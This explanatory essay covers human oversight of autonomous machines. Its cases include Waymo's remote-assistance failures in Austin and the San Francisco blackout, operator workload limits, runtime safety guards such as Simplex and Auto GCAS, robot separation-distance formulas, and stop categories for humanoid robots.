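At about 7.55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped first. Three cars then overtook the bus. The Waymo sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited for a reply, another car drove past. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo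 drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind followed. None of the six vehicles that passed the bus hit anyone.

The Waymo obeyed the law until a person answered its question about the bus. Its software can reject a path that runs into a cyclist because its own sensors detect the cyclist. But it requested help with the bus because it could not interpret the scene confidently, so it presumably had little basis for rejecting the answer. A safer design would require more support for a "No" than for a "Yes", such as agreement from a second agent, because waiting behind a bus for another half minute does almost no harm, while driving off could kill a child.

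Neither distance nor a fraction of a second's delay is likely to explain what happened, because the agent was in Michigan and the car was standing still. Markey's office wondered whether the agent had lacked a US driving licence or had seen an outdated picture. Licences are a reasonable concern more generally, since about half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and hold local ones.

CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* counted at least two dozen such violations in Austin by late January. The school district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while school buses were running, but the company refused. That operating limit would have worked no matter what a remote agent told the car. Waymo said in its defence that its cars meet thousands of school buses a week, had hit nobody in these incidents, and do better than human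 drivers. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, roughly estimated that they do perhaps ten times worse. Settling this would require counting how many stopped buses Waymo's cars and human drivers each meet, and how many they pass.

In November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether Waymo's 2025 recall had solved the problem (Chen, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, 2026). The inquiry covers 2,895 cars, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the regulator's filing, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Most of the incidents NHTSA had counted came after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the fix. The regulator has not found that the fix failed, and Waymo reports no citations since March. The January incident, which also came after the fix, shows that although better software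 may make a car stop for the bus, a wrong answer can still send it on.

### The San Francisco blackout

An agent answered wrongly in Austin, and in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 agents could not answer fast enough. A fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of the city, including traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from an agent and wait for a reply before crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

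Waymo (2026) gave California's utilities regulator a fuller account. Some lights were out from noon but caused the cars little trouble. At about 5 p.m. confirmation requests rose well above normal and the agents fell behind. Waymo suspended rides at about 5.55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the blackout area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, some of them for ordinary reasons such as congestion. More than 96% of these stops ended when the car drove on by itself. In the rest, people had to go and retrieve the car. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, gave the number of stops as the number of cars when it wrote of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

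*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Firefighters at the burning substation had to move another Waymo so that more crews could get in. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Eventually the mayor contacted the company himself. Reports of trouble peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended rides, because the cars still had to get off the streets.

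At these junctions the cars depended on their remote agents, although Waymo describes the agents as advisers whom the software can do without. The request for confirmation had made each agent what Baum and Laux call a gate, and hundreds of cars needed confirmation at once.

People have offered other explanations. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* blamed the loss of the mobile network. Some cars may have lost their connection, but disconnected cars could not have sent a flood of requests. Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" and no apparent fault in the cars' software. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith speculates that the company had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests, and he points to pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. In such a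 jam, the order in which requests are answered matters, because helping the car at the front may free five behind it.

### Why the queue grew so fast

Waymo has not published how often its cars request help or how long each request takes to answer, so the numbers in this example are assumptions. Suppose an agent needs 20 seconds per request, so that 70 agents can answer 210 requests a minute. If each of 3,000 cars sends a request once every 30 minutes, the agents receive 100 a minute and are busy less than half the time.

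Suppose a blackout affects 800 of the cars, and each needs help at another junction two minutes after its last answer. If none had to wait, they would send 400 requests a minute. The other 2,200 cars still send about 73. If the agents keep up with those, they can give the 800 affected cars 137 answers a minute, or one per car every 5.8 minutes. Each car spends two of those minutes driving and nearly four waiting, so about 525 of the 800 are standing still at any moment.

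| | Normal evening | Blackout | Blackout, but cars ask less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected cars | None | 800, asking after 2 minutes | 800, asking after 10 minutes |
| Requests a minute if nobody had to wait | 100 | 473 | 153 |
| Answers the agents can give a minute | 210 | 210 | 210 |
| Time until an affected car gets its answer | About 20 seconds | Nearly 4 minutes | About 20 seconds |

If the agents instead took requests in order of arrival, all cars would wait about three and a half minutes, including those in Phoenix, where the lights were on.

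Staffing for average demand can leave a company short of operators in a blackout, when hundreds of cars have the same problem at the same time. When cars run into trouble independently, their requests spread out. With an average of 100 requests a minute, most minutes would bring between 80 and 120, and a minute with 210 would practically never happen. In a blackout the failures are correlated, so a large fleet no longer smooths them out. A stalled car also does more harm then, because emergency services are busier. San Francisco's emergency line took about 40% more calls than usual on the day of the blackout, and over 24 hours the fire department received 58% more.

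Hiring more agents is an expensive remedy on its own. In the example, even 140 agents could not keep up, and most of them would have little to do on a normal evening. Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher and former adviser to NHTSA, still wants the federal government to require backup staff for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). She argues that remote staff exist for the moments when the software does not respond as it should, so they have to be available then.

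The table's last column shows a cheaper remedy, which is to have the cars request confirmation less often. Waymo has marked blackout areas for its cars so that they need less confirmation at dark signals. However, the software then crosses more junctions without the human check that Waymo had introduced out of caution. This may be acceptable, since agents can also be wrong, as in Austin, but someone should check whether the cars cross dark junctions as safely without confirmation.

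A company can also take cars off the road before the queue forms. In the example, the agents could serve about 270 of the affected cars without delay, so the company would have to withdraw more than 500. Waymo had up to five hours between the first dark signals and the surge. It began recalling cars at about 3 p.m., but only because its own facilities had lost power. Waymo now has an alarm for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. Zoox told Markey that it tracks how busy its staff are and reduces the number of available robotaxis if necessary.

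These measures deal with blackouts, but other events can also affect many cars at once. Waymo cars were involved in gridlock during San Francisco's celebrations on 4 July 2026, and Mayor Daniel Lurie then asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (2026)). This gridlock may have had a different cause, and a company that prepares only for the kind of surge it has already seen will probably be unprepared for others.

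### How many machines can one person manage?

Robotics researchers call this number fan-out. A simple formula divides the time a machine can run without help by the time a person needs to help it, and adds one for the machine she is helping:

*fan-out = time without help ÷ time to help + 1*

Under the assumptions above, one agent could serve 91 cars on a normal evening (30 minutes divided by 20 seconds, plus one) but only seven during the blackout. With China's limit of three cars per remote safety officer, each officer would have spare capacity even during the blackout, but a fleet of 3,000 cars would need 1,000 officers on duty.

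The formula assumes that people can work without pause and never lose track, so it gives an upper limit. In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, Cummings and Guerlain (2007) tested 42 US Navy personnel who redirected simulated missiles in flight. They performed markedly worse and understood the situation less well with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12. The researchers suggested that performance drops once people are busy about 70% of the time. By that standard, one agent could serve about 64 cars on a normal evening and five in the blackout.

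People can supervise far more machines if they direct them as groups. In *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker studied military field exercises in which one commander was in charge of more than 100 drones and ground robots. The commander assigned tasks to groups of robots and left the details to their software. The commander's estimated workload often rose above the level the researchers considered an overload, but only for a few minutes at a time, and the missions went ahead. This is impressive evidence about workload, but it does not show that the commander would have noticed if one robot had headed for the wrong building.

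Whether one remote agent for every 43 cars is enough depends on the agent's job. One person may easily handle occasional questions from 43 cars that can wait safely, but cannot hope to spot errors that the software has missed. The ratio can also hide a shortage of people with particular skills. Waymo reserves collisions and other complex emergencies for a team based entirely in the United States, and only about half of Waymo's agents work there. If the same split applies on each shift, that team has at most 35 people on duty for 3,000 cars.

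### The argument from the crash record

The companies' best argument is that their vehicles are safe with the staff they have. Waymo told Markey that in its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. In a newer analysis of more than 270 million miles, which Fortune reported on in November 2026, the company found 82% fewer injury crashes of any severity. If remote staff had to rescue the cars from danger every few miles, slow or occasionally wrong answers should have caused many more injuries. The record fits Waymo's claim that its software does the driving and is a strong reason not to demand a human driver for every car.

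The record is less informative about remote assistance itself. Because it measures the software and the staff together, it can't show how the cars would do with fewer agents. Motional says remote assistance has never contributed to a crash or near miss involving its vehicles, but Waymo and May Mobility treated their answers to that question as confidential. Crash statistics also leave out much of the harm described in this section, such as the incident in Austin, where the car hit nobody, or a patient waiting 40 more minutes for an ambulance.

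Smith has a more basic doubt about the claim that the software is always responsible. He thinks a Level 4 car arguably belongs at Level 3, among the cars that may need a person to take over, if it merely pauses in a traffic lane until an agent answers where a human driver would not. On that view, the car depends on the agents to work, and the company has to show that it has enough of them for the worst hour as well as the average one.

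In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD visited one of Waymo's centres for remote staff, examined the training and daily operations, and confirmed that they followed the industry's best practice. In its description of the audit, Waymo mentions no test of what happens when hundreds of cars request help at once. San Francisco wants regulators to require emergency plans that grow with the size of the fleet, and exercises with the city to test them. A company could begin by replaying the requests of 20 December to a normal shift of agents, with no real cars connected, and timing their responses.

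## How can people control machines that act faster than they can?

Waymo's remote agents can spend several seconds on a question because the car's own software does the emergency braking. Robots, missiles and aircraft also create situations that end before a person has understood them. People can still influence what a machine does in that time, but mostly through choices they make beforehand. They can set limits on its actions, slow it down near people, add a simple mechanism that overrides it, or make it wait for approval before its most serious actions.

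### Choosing the limits in advance

An anti-ship missile that skims the waves stays below the horizon until it is close. A radar 16 metres above the water can first detect a missile flying at 4 metres when it is about 25 kilometres away. The missile arrives about 80 seconds later if it travels at 300 metres a second, or 27 seconds later at 900 metres a second. A gun that can hit it only within the last 1.5 kilometres has five seconds to stop the slower missile and less than two to stop the faster one. If three missiles arrive together, nobody has time to consider them one at a time.

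Crews therefore choose a mode in advance. Typically they can hold fire, let the computer track threats while a person gives the order to shoot, or let the system shoot by itself at anything that meets set criteria. A captain would hold fire in a friendly port but might choose automatic fire for an hour while passing a coast from which someone has just launched missiles. She has time to make that choice carefully and to check which airliners and friendly ships are nearby.

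With this approach, a person still decides whether the time and place justify automatic fire, but not whether to fire at a particular object, so the choice of criteria matters a great deal. Suppose the system fires only at objects below 50 metres that are approaching the ship at more than 200 metres a second. An airliner is too high and a fishing boat is too slow, but a friendly jet flying low towards the ship meets both criteria. The Patriot battery that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 was more prone to this kind of error because its criteria were so broad. Narrower criteria might have spared the Tornado, but could also have excluded a weapon that planners didn't know Iraq had.

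A crew needs to understand what a mode does to choose it sensibly. As Wood notes, the US directive on autonomous weapons requires that trained operators can readily understand a system, see its status and follow clear procedures to turn its functions on and off. It would also make sense for an automatic mode to end after a set time unless someone renews it, because the captain's knowledge of the traffic goes out of date.

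Advance limits on speed and force can protect people from robots even when no sensor detects them. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) explains that, under the technical specification ISO/TS 15066, a robot may touch a person while moving if the energy it transfers stays below a threshold. Engineers convert that threshold into a maximum speed:

*maximum speed = F ÷ √(k × m)*

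Here *F* is the largest force that the body part may take, *k* is its stiffness, and *m* combines the moving masses of the robot and the body part. Suppose *F* is 140 newtons, *k* is 25 newtons per millimetre, and the masses are 10 kg for the robot and 40 kg for the body part, which combine to 8 kg. The robot must then stay below about 0.31 metres a second. If its moving mass were 20 kg, the speed limit would fall to 0.24 metres a second. The calculation assumes a blunt arm. A robot holding a knife could injure someone at a much lower speed. This form of protection requires the robot to move slowly all day, even when nobody is near it.

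### Slowing down near people

A robot that can detect people needs to slow down only when they approach. For this, engineers calculate the distance at which the robot must begin to stop so that it is no longer moving when a person reaches it. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) sets out the terms of the rule in ISO/TS 15066:

*distance = person's travel + robot's travel while reacting + robot's travel while braking + allowances*

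Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres a second towards a robot that is moving towards her at 1 metre a second. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes evenly to a halt in another 0.3 seconds.

- The person walks for the whole 0.4 seconds, so she covers 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 metres.
- The robot covers 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 metres before it starts to brake.
- Its average speed while braking is 0.5 metres a second, so it covers another 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 metres.

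The total of 0.89 metres excludes allowances for how far a hand can reach into the protected area before the sensor detects it, and for errors in locating the person and the robot. *Distributed Virtual Model Control* used allowances of 8, 2 and 2 centimetres in its experiment, which would bring the distance here to 1.01 metres.

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, keeps this approach. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), the formulas have moved from the technical specification into a normative annex, which manufacturers must follow to claim they meet the standard. The new edition also links the method more explicitly to functional safety, the discipline of making sure protective equipment works reliably.

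The same calculation shows why a person with a stop button can't do this job. If an alert supervisor needed one second to react, the distance would grow from 0.89 to 3.23 metres. In a small workshop, the robot would have to stop almost every time someone walked past.

Engineers can also use the rule in reverse to find the highest safe speed at each distance. With the same brakes and reaction time, and leaving out the allowances, the limits are:

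| Distance to the approaching person | Highest speed towards her |
|---|---|
| 1.50 m | 1.63 m/s |
| 0.89 m | 1.00 m/s |
| 0.50 m | 0.52 m/s |
| 0.16 m | Must be stationary |

Many factories use a simpler arrangement. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes robot cells in which a laser scanner monitors an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The robot runs at its normal speed when both fields are clear, slows steadily as someone crosses the warning field, and stops when they enter the protective field. If the warning field began 2 metres away and the protective field 0.9 metres away, a person standing at 1.45 metres would halve the robot's speed, and a ten-second movement would take about twenty seconds.

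That delay gives the factory a reason to shrink the fields. The paper proposes tracking where people stand, then comparing possible settings by their cost, their effect on working time and the space they take up. A slower robot is sometimes the better choice. With the same brakes, a robot that always moved at half a metre a second would need a field of only 0.49 metres. It might get more done than a robot that moved twice as fast but kept stopping for people passing 0.7 metres away.

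The result also depends on what engineers assume about people. *Distributed Virtual Model Control* describes an experiment in which a robot shared a small workspace with seated participants' hands. The calculation used a top speed of 0.8 metres a second for the person and 0.3 for the robot. With even braking, those speeds give a distance of about 35 centimetres. People can move a hand faster than 0.8 metres a second, so someone who reached out suddenly might touch the robot before it stopped.

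### Giving a person time to object

Another way to slow a machine is to make it announce an action and wait a few seconds so that a person can veto it. Unlike limits set in advance, this lets a person judge each case. It works best when waiting does little harm. For example, a drone watching a parked tank could announce its target and give an operator a minute to notice an ambulance behind it.

A ship under attack has less time. A missile travelling at 300 metres a second comes 3 kilometres closer during a ten-second veto window. The captain might accept this when the missile is still 25 kilometres away, but not when it is already within range of the ship's gun.

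The one-second pause in the software of Uber's test car in Tempe was something like a veto window. At 44 mph, the car travelled about 20 metres in that second. Because no sound alerted the operator to the pause, it reduced the distance left for braking without giving the operator a real chance to act.

The designer also has to choose whether the machine acts or does nothing if the operator doesn't respond in time. On a ship, either default could be disastrous if the operator is distracted.

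A person who supervises many machines may also have to divide their attention between overlapping veto windows. Suppose each of 40 robots opens a ten-second window about once every ten minutes, at random. Whenever one opens, there is nearly a 50% chance that another will open before it closes. Longer windows would give the supervisor more time for each decision, but they would also overlap more often.

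### A simple controller on standby

When people have no time to veto an action, engineers can add a runtime guard, a simple and separately checked mechanism that overrides a complex controller before it leaves its operating limits. One well-known design is Simplex. *S3A* (2012) describes its principle as "using simplicity to control complexity". Engineers have used Simplex in remote-controlled cars, pacemakers and aircraft electronics.

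*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes the three parts of the Simplex architecture. A high-performance controller runs the machine in normal operation and may be too complicated to verify fully. A high-assurance controller does something much simpler that engineers can verify, such as braking. A decision module switches from the first to the second when the next action could be unsafe, and may switch back when the danger has passed.

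The decision module has to act before the machine breaks a limit. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 mph. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. A state is safe only if the simple controller could still prevent harm from there.

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes a check based on this idea. The module predicts what would happen if the complex controller ran for one more interval and the simple controller then took over permanently. Suppose a warehouse trolley moving at 2 metres a second can brake at 2 metres per second squared, so it needs 1 metre to stop. If the module checks ten times a second, the trolley moves 20 centimetres between checks.

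When a shelf is 1.3 metres ahead, one more interval would leave 1.1 metres, which is enough to stop, so the complex controller carries on. At 1.1 metres, another interval would leave only 0.9 metres, so the simple controller brakes immediately and the trolley stops 10 centimetres from the shelf.

The engineers need to know what the complex controller is about to do and whether the brakes can still stop the trolley, but not how the controller works, so they can replace it without repeating the whole safety analysis. Hobbs and colleagues describe a laboratory called the Robotarium, where strangers upload their own code to run a group of small robots. The staff could not check every program by hand, so a software guard corrects any command that would make the robots collide.

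Simplex limits performance. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) explains that simple switching conditions become overcautious when the mathematical proofs behind them are restrictive. If the warehouse's engineers could prove only that the trolley brakes at 1 metre per second squared on a wet floor, the guard would have to allow 2 metres for braking, and the trolley would always stop a metre too early on a dry floor.

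An abrupt switch can also wear out brakes or throw off a load. If the module hands control back as soon as the trolley slows, the complex controller may speed up again, and the trolley will lurch as control switches back and forth. Designers can prevent this by keeping the simple controller in charge until the path is clear or a person has looked at the problem.

### Braking gently with a control barrier

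A control barrier intervenes more gradually than Simplex. It uses a number *h*, the machine's margin to the unsafe region, which is positive when the machine is safe and zero at the boundary. The machine must always satisfy this condition:

*dh/dt + αh ≥ 0*

Here, *dh/dt* is the rate at which the margin changes, and *α* is a positive number that the designer chooses. The smaller the margin, the more slowly the machine may reduce it, and at the boundary the machine may not reduce it at all. If the machine starts inside the safe region and always satisfies the condition, it stays there.

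For the trolley, the distance to the shelf is not a good choice of *h*, because a fast trolley may be unable to stop even while the distance is still positive. A better choice is the distance that would remain after full braking. At 2 metres a second the trolley needs 1 metre to stop, so its margin is 1 metre when the shelf is 2 metres away. With *α* set to 2 per second, the condition requires the following:

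| Distance to shelf at 2 m/s | Margin *h* | Braking required |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m | 1.0 m | None yet |
| 1.5 m | 0.5 m | At least 1 m/s², half the maximum |
| 1.0 m | 0 | 2 m/s², the maximum |

If the complex controller already brakes hard enough, the guard changes nothing. Otherwise, the guard makes the smallest correction that meets the condition. A larger *α* lets the trolley brake later and harder. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) applies the same method to the separation rule, with a margin based on how close the person and the robot would get while the robot was stopping.

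### The aircraft that pulls up by itself

The best evidence that a guard can save lives comes from a system that overrides human pilots. In May 2016, a student flying an F-16 fighter over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues recount that the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The student's instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed three orders to recover. At about the time of the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the student regained consciousness during the recovery and pulled up harder.

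The instructor was an attentive overseer with a clear view, but his only way to intervene was through the person who needed rescuing.

Auto GCAS is a form of Simplex in which the pilot takes the place of the complex controller. It continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began immediately, and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. If the path touches the safety buffer above the ground, the system starts the recovery. On the F-16, the recovery is always a roll to wings level followed by a pull-up at five times the force of gravity.

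The designers wanted the automatic recovery system to act so late that an alert pilot would already have pulled up. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, the designers decided that an automatic recovery would not count as a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment it could still prevent a crash.

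The designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. The system must not start a recovery during a landing or aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is flying too slowly, or when equipment it relies on has failed. The pilot can interrupt a recovery, start one by hand, choose a smaller safety buffer for low flying, or switch the system off.

Hobbs and colleagues say this order helped pilots accept the system. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off.

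In *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which helped develop the system, credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin, another developer, counts 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. Crashes into the ground cause 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, and AFRL says the system can prevent 98% of those crashes. In tests that ended in 2010, it made 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure, according to the U.S. Air Force. Even so, the true failure rate could be as high as about 1 in 560. The counts of pilots and aircraft saved come from the developers, but there is little doubt that the student in the 2016 case would have died without the system.

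Auto GCAS protects only against crashes into the ground, the danger it was designed for. Wetsig, in *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*, reports that midair collisions, which the system does not prevent, cause about 24% of F-16 losses. Engineers have built a version that prevents them, but when Wetsig wrote, the aircraft lacked a suitable data link for sharing their positions.

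Taiwan plans to fit Auto GCAS to all its F-16Vs by the end of 2028. Taipei Times' *F-16 collision avoidance upgrade to begin in July* (2026) reports that lawmakers demanded faster installation after one of the jets disappeared in January. The air force has said a computer failure could have caused the crash. If so, Auto GCAS might not have saved the pilot, because it relies on the aircraft's equipment.

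### Guards for robots run by AI models

Some new robots use vision-language-action models, large AI models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. These robots can handle many tasks that nobody programmed individually, so their behaviour is hard to verify in advance. This gives engineers a strong reason to add a guard.

*Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes two earlier approaches that leave the model unchanged. One corrects the robot's movements as it runs so that it avoids collisions. The other enforces rules that depend on what objects are, such as keeping a full cup away from a laptop. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) and *VLPSA* (2026) extend this kind of protection to the robot's whole body, since its elbow can hit someone even when its hand stays clear.

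A guard can prevent an accident by stopping the robot from doing its task. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), a robot trained to lift an open bag spilled what was inside. With one type of guard, it no longer spilled anything, but it no longer lifted the bag either. Anyone testing such a guard therefore needs to report how often the robot finishes its task as well as how often it causes harm.

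The paper traces the problem partly to how engineers train these guards. If the training examples are labelled only "safe" or "unsafe", the guard can't detect how close the robot is to trouble until the last moment. Engineers also train the guard mainly on cautious behaviour, then use it to assess a robot that behaves quite differently.

*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) investigates a guard that accepts rules in ordinary language. A trained critic estimates whether the robot's next movement would break the rule, and if so, a second trained controller takes over. This could let a nurse tell a hospital robot to keep away from a patient's drip without calling an engineer. But the critic and the backup controller are too complex for engineers to verify as they would a brake. The guard is also a learned system checking another learned system, and both may misunderstand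 the same unusual scene. If a robot is strong enough to injure people, it would be sensible to keep a simple limit on its speed and force as well.

### When the sensors are wrong or the hazard is new

A guard that depends on sensors can fail when their measurements are wrong. Suppose the scanner in the earlier example measures the walking person's distance as 0.89 metres when it is really 0.69 metres. The robot starts braking too late and is still moving at about 0.37 metres a second when it touches her, which is above the contact limit calculated earlier. If the scanner doesn't detect her because she is crouching, the robot doesn't brake at all.

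Auto GCAS could cause a crash if its sensors failed. Hobbs and colleagues explain that a faulty navigation system must not make Auto GCAS roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. Auto GCAS therefore checks its inputs and does not act if it finds a failure. This is safer, but the pilot may lose its protection when other equipment is already failing.

The right sensitivity for a safeguard depends on how much harm a false alarm does. A lift door that reopens when nobody is in the way wastes a few seconds, so its designers can accept many false alarms to avoid crushing someone. A fighter jet that pulls up without reason may ruin a mission and lead the pilot to switch the safeguard off.

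The guard can also fail. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* points out that Simplex guarantees safety only if the simple controller and the decision module run correctly. If they share a computer with the complex controller, one crash could disable all three. *S3A* describes putting the guard on a separate chip, which also helps if an attacker takes over the main computer.

Unforeseen hazards are harder to deal with, because *h* measures the margin only to the dangers that engineers have described. A guard that keeps a robot from hitting people will not stop it from blocking a fire exit. Two guards can also conflict. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, an aircraft may be about to hit the ground and leave its permitted area at the same time. The designers of one system had thought of both dangers and could rank them by urgency, so the system avoids the ground even if that takes the aircraft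 over the boundary.

### Waiting for approval when a mistake is permanent

People are often better than software at recognising that a situation is new, if they have time to think. This is a reason to give a machine more freedom for some actions than for others. Sharma and Pursiainen propose four arrangements for infrastructure such as electricity grids. Software acts alone when people are physically too slow, such as when a failure must be stopped from spreading through the grid. It runs routine operations under a supervisor who can override it. It waits for approval before actions with serious consequences, such as restoring or reconfiguring a service. In a crisis, people set its goals and limits.

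A grid might use several of these arrangements within one hour. When a storm brings down a power line, software can disconnect it in milliseconds, but reconnecting it can wait until an engineer has confirmed that no repair worker is touching the cable. Disconnecting a line by mistake may leave a street dark for ten minutes, but reconnecting one by mistake could kill someone, so a person makes that decision even though the power cut lasts longer.

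Two questions do most of the work in sorting actions: can people undo a mistake, and is it dangerous to wait?

| | Waiting does little harm | Waiting is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| **People can undo a mistake** | Let the machine act and review it later | Let the machine act under a supervisor who can reverse it |
| **A mistake is permanent** | Require approval | Allow the action only within narrow advance limits, with a guard |

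Graded autonomy offers least help in cases like shooting at an incoming missile. Nobody can undo the shot if the object turns out to be an airliner, but waiting for approval may let a real missile sink the ship. Control therefore has to depend mostly on limits set in advance. If planners can't make those limits narrow enough, the only safe choice may be not to use the automatic mode in that place.

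Sorting actions in advance also requires people to predict which ones will be serious. Reconnecting power to an ordinary street may seem routine, but it can be dangerous if someone has plugged a generator into the same circuit. Sharma and Pursiainen accept that neither software nor people cope well with surprises. Software may behave unpredictably when events go beyond its designers' assumptions, and people under stress narrow their attention and make more mistakes. Sharma and Pursiainen recommend realistic exercises and simulations, which would also show whether approvers can tell a dangerous request from a harmless one.

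### Does a guard replace human control?

The main objection to guards is that they move decisions from the people using a machine to the engineers who built it. In the 2016 rescue, nobody in the aircraft decided to pull up. Engineers had chosen the manoeuvre, the safety buffer and the moment to act years earlier. Engineers make similar decisions for a factory robot, such as what walking speed to assume for a worker and how much force the robot may apply to her arm. These technical settings determine how much risk she bears. The engineers may never meet her, and their employer benefits if the robot works faster.

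This objection is weak for Auto GCAS. The pilot almost certainly wants to avoid the ground, and the guard leaves her free to do everything else. Pilots also helped set its timing, and they can interrupt it or switch it off. In Wood's terms, a pilot who understands the system and leaves it on is extending her will to the moments when she can't act. The student who passed out had no control over his aircraft, and the guard's intervention let him regain it.

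The objection is stronger when the people at risk had no part in choosing the settings. A worker beside a robot usually can't change its protective field, and a pedestrian may not know that a delivery robot has one. Removing the guard wouldn't give either of them control, but their employer or city could give them some influence over it. A factory could show workers the assumptions behind the separation distance and let them test the robot before it enters service. It could also record every intervention, as Auto GCAS does, and have workers and engineers review the settings together.

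Letting people override a guard preserves human control but can also remove the protection, so it needs similar care. An F-16 pilot who switches off Auto GCAS mainly risks her own life. When Uber disabled the Volvo's automatic braking, it mainly endangered people outside the car, including Elaine Herzberg, who had no say in the decision. A company that wants to switch off a guard on a public road should have to convince a regulator that the replacement protects people at least as well.

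## Does a stop command make a machine safe?

Runtime guards and people with stop buttons can both tell a machine to stop, and laws such as the EU's AI Act require manufacturers to provide a way to do so. But the machine still has to receive the command, slow down and settle into a state that doesn't hurt anyone. Which state is safe depends on how the machine is built and what is around it.

### Three ways to stop

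IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. A category 0 stop immediately cuts power to the motors. It suits machines that stop quickly without power, such as a small conveyor or a robot arm whose brakes engage when they lose power. A category 0 stop is also the easiest to trust because it doesn't depend on software.

A category 1 stop uses power to brake the machine and cuts the power once the machine is still. It suits heavy machinery that would otherwise coast. A steel roller might take 40 seconds to coast to rest but only three if its motor brakes it. Ten seconds after a category 0 stop, the roller could still crush a worker's hand. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns people to stay out of the area while a machine coasts down.

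A category 2 stop halts the machine but leaves the power on, so a robot arm can pause while holding a part and then resume. But a fault could make a powered machine move again. *Stop Category*, a guide from the sensor maker wenglor, therefore restricts category 2 stops to changes of operating mode and rules them out for emergencies.

Emergency stops usually rest on the assumption that a machine without power is harmless. But ISO 13850, the emergency stop standard, exempts machines whose risk an emergency stop would not reduce, according to StandICT.eu's *Safety of machinery — Emergency stop function*.

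### Why a humanoid can't just switch off

A humanoid robot stays upright by constantly adjusting its joints, so if it loses power mid-stride, it falls. Some models now weigh nearly 200 pounds, according to Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*. If a rigid body 1.7 metres tall topples from standing, its top hits the floor at about 7 metres a second, more than 20 times the contact limit of 0.31 metres a second calculated earlier for a robot arm. Manufacturers say they know of no serious injuries caused by humanoids, but few people have worked close to one.

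*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the "fail-passive gap". A conventional machine stays safe without power or a working computer, but a humanoid needs both to stand still. The Siemens engineers tentatively compare a humanoid's emergency stop to category 1. But a robot that stands under power indefinitely is closer to category 2, which is not meant for emergencies. A humanoid that sat down before cutting its power would fit category 1 better.

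Whether a stop is safe also depends on when the command arrives. A humanoid with both feet on the ground can slow down quickly, but one balancing on one foot usually has to finish its step first. If it brakes too hard, it may fall over.

Ding and colleagues tested a small humanoid, the Unitree G1, in a 3 by 1.5 metre work cell. If a person crossed a light beam, a safety controller sent the robot a wireless stop command. In the worst case, the robot would take about 1.1 seconds to come to a standstill after the person crossed the beam. At the standard walking speed of 1.6 metres a second, the person would cover 1.76 metres in that time, and the robot might be walking towards her.

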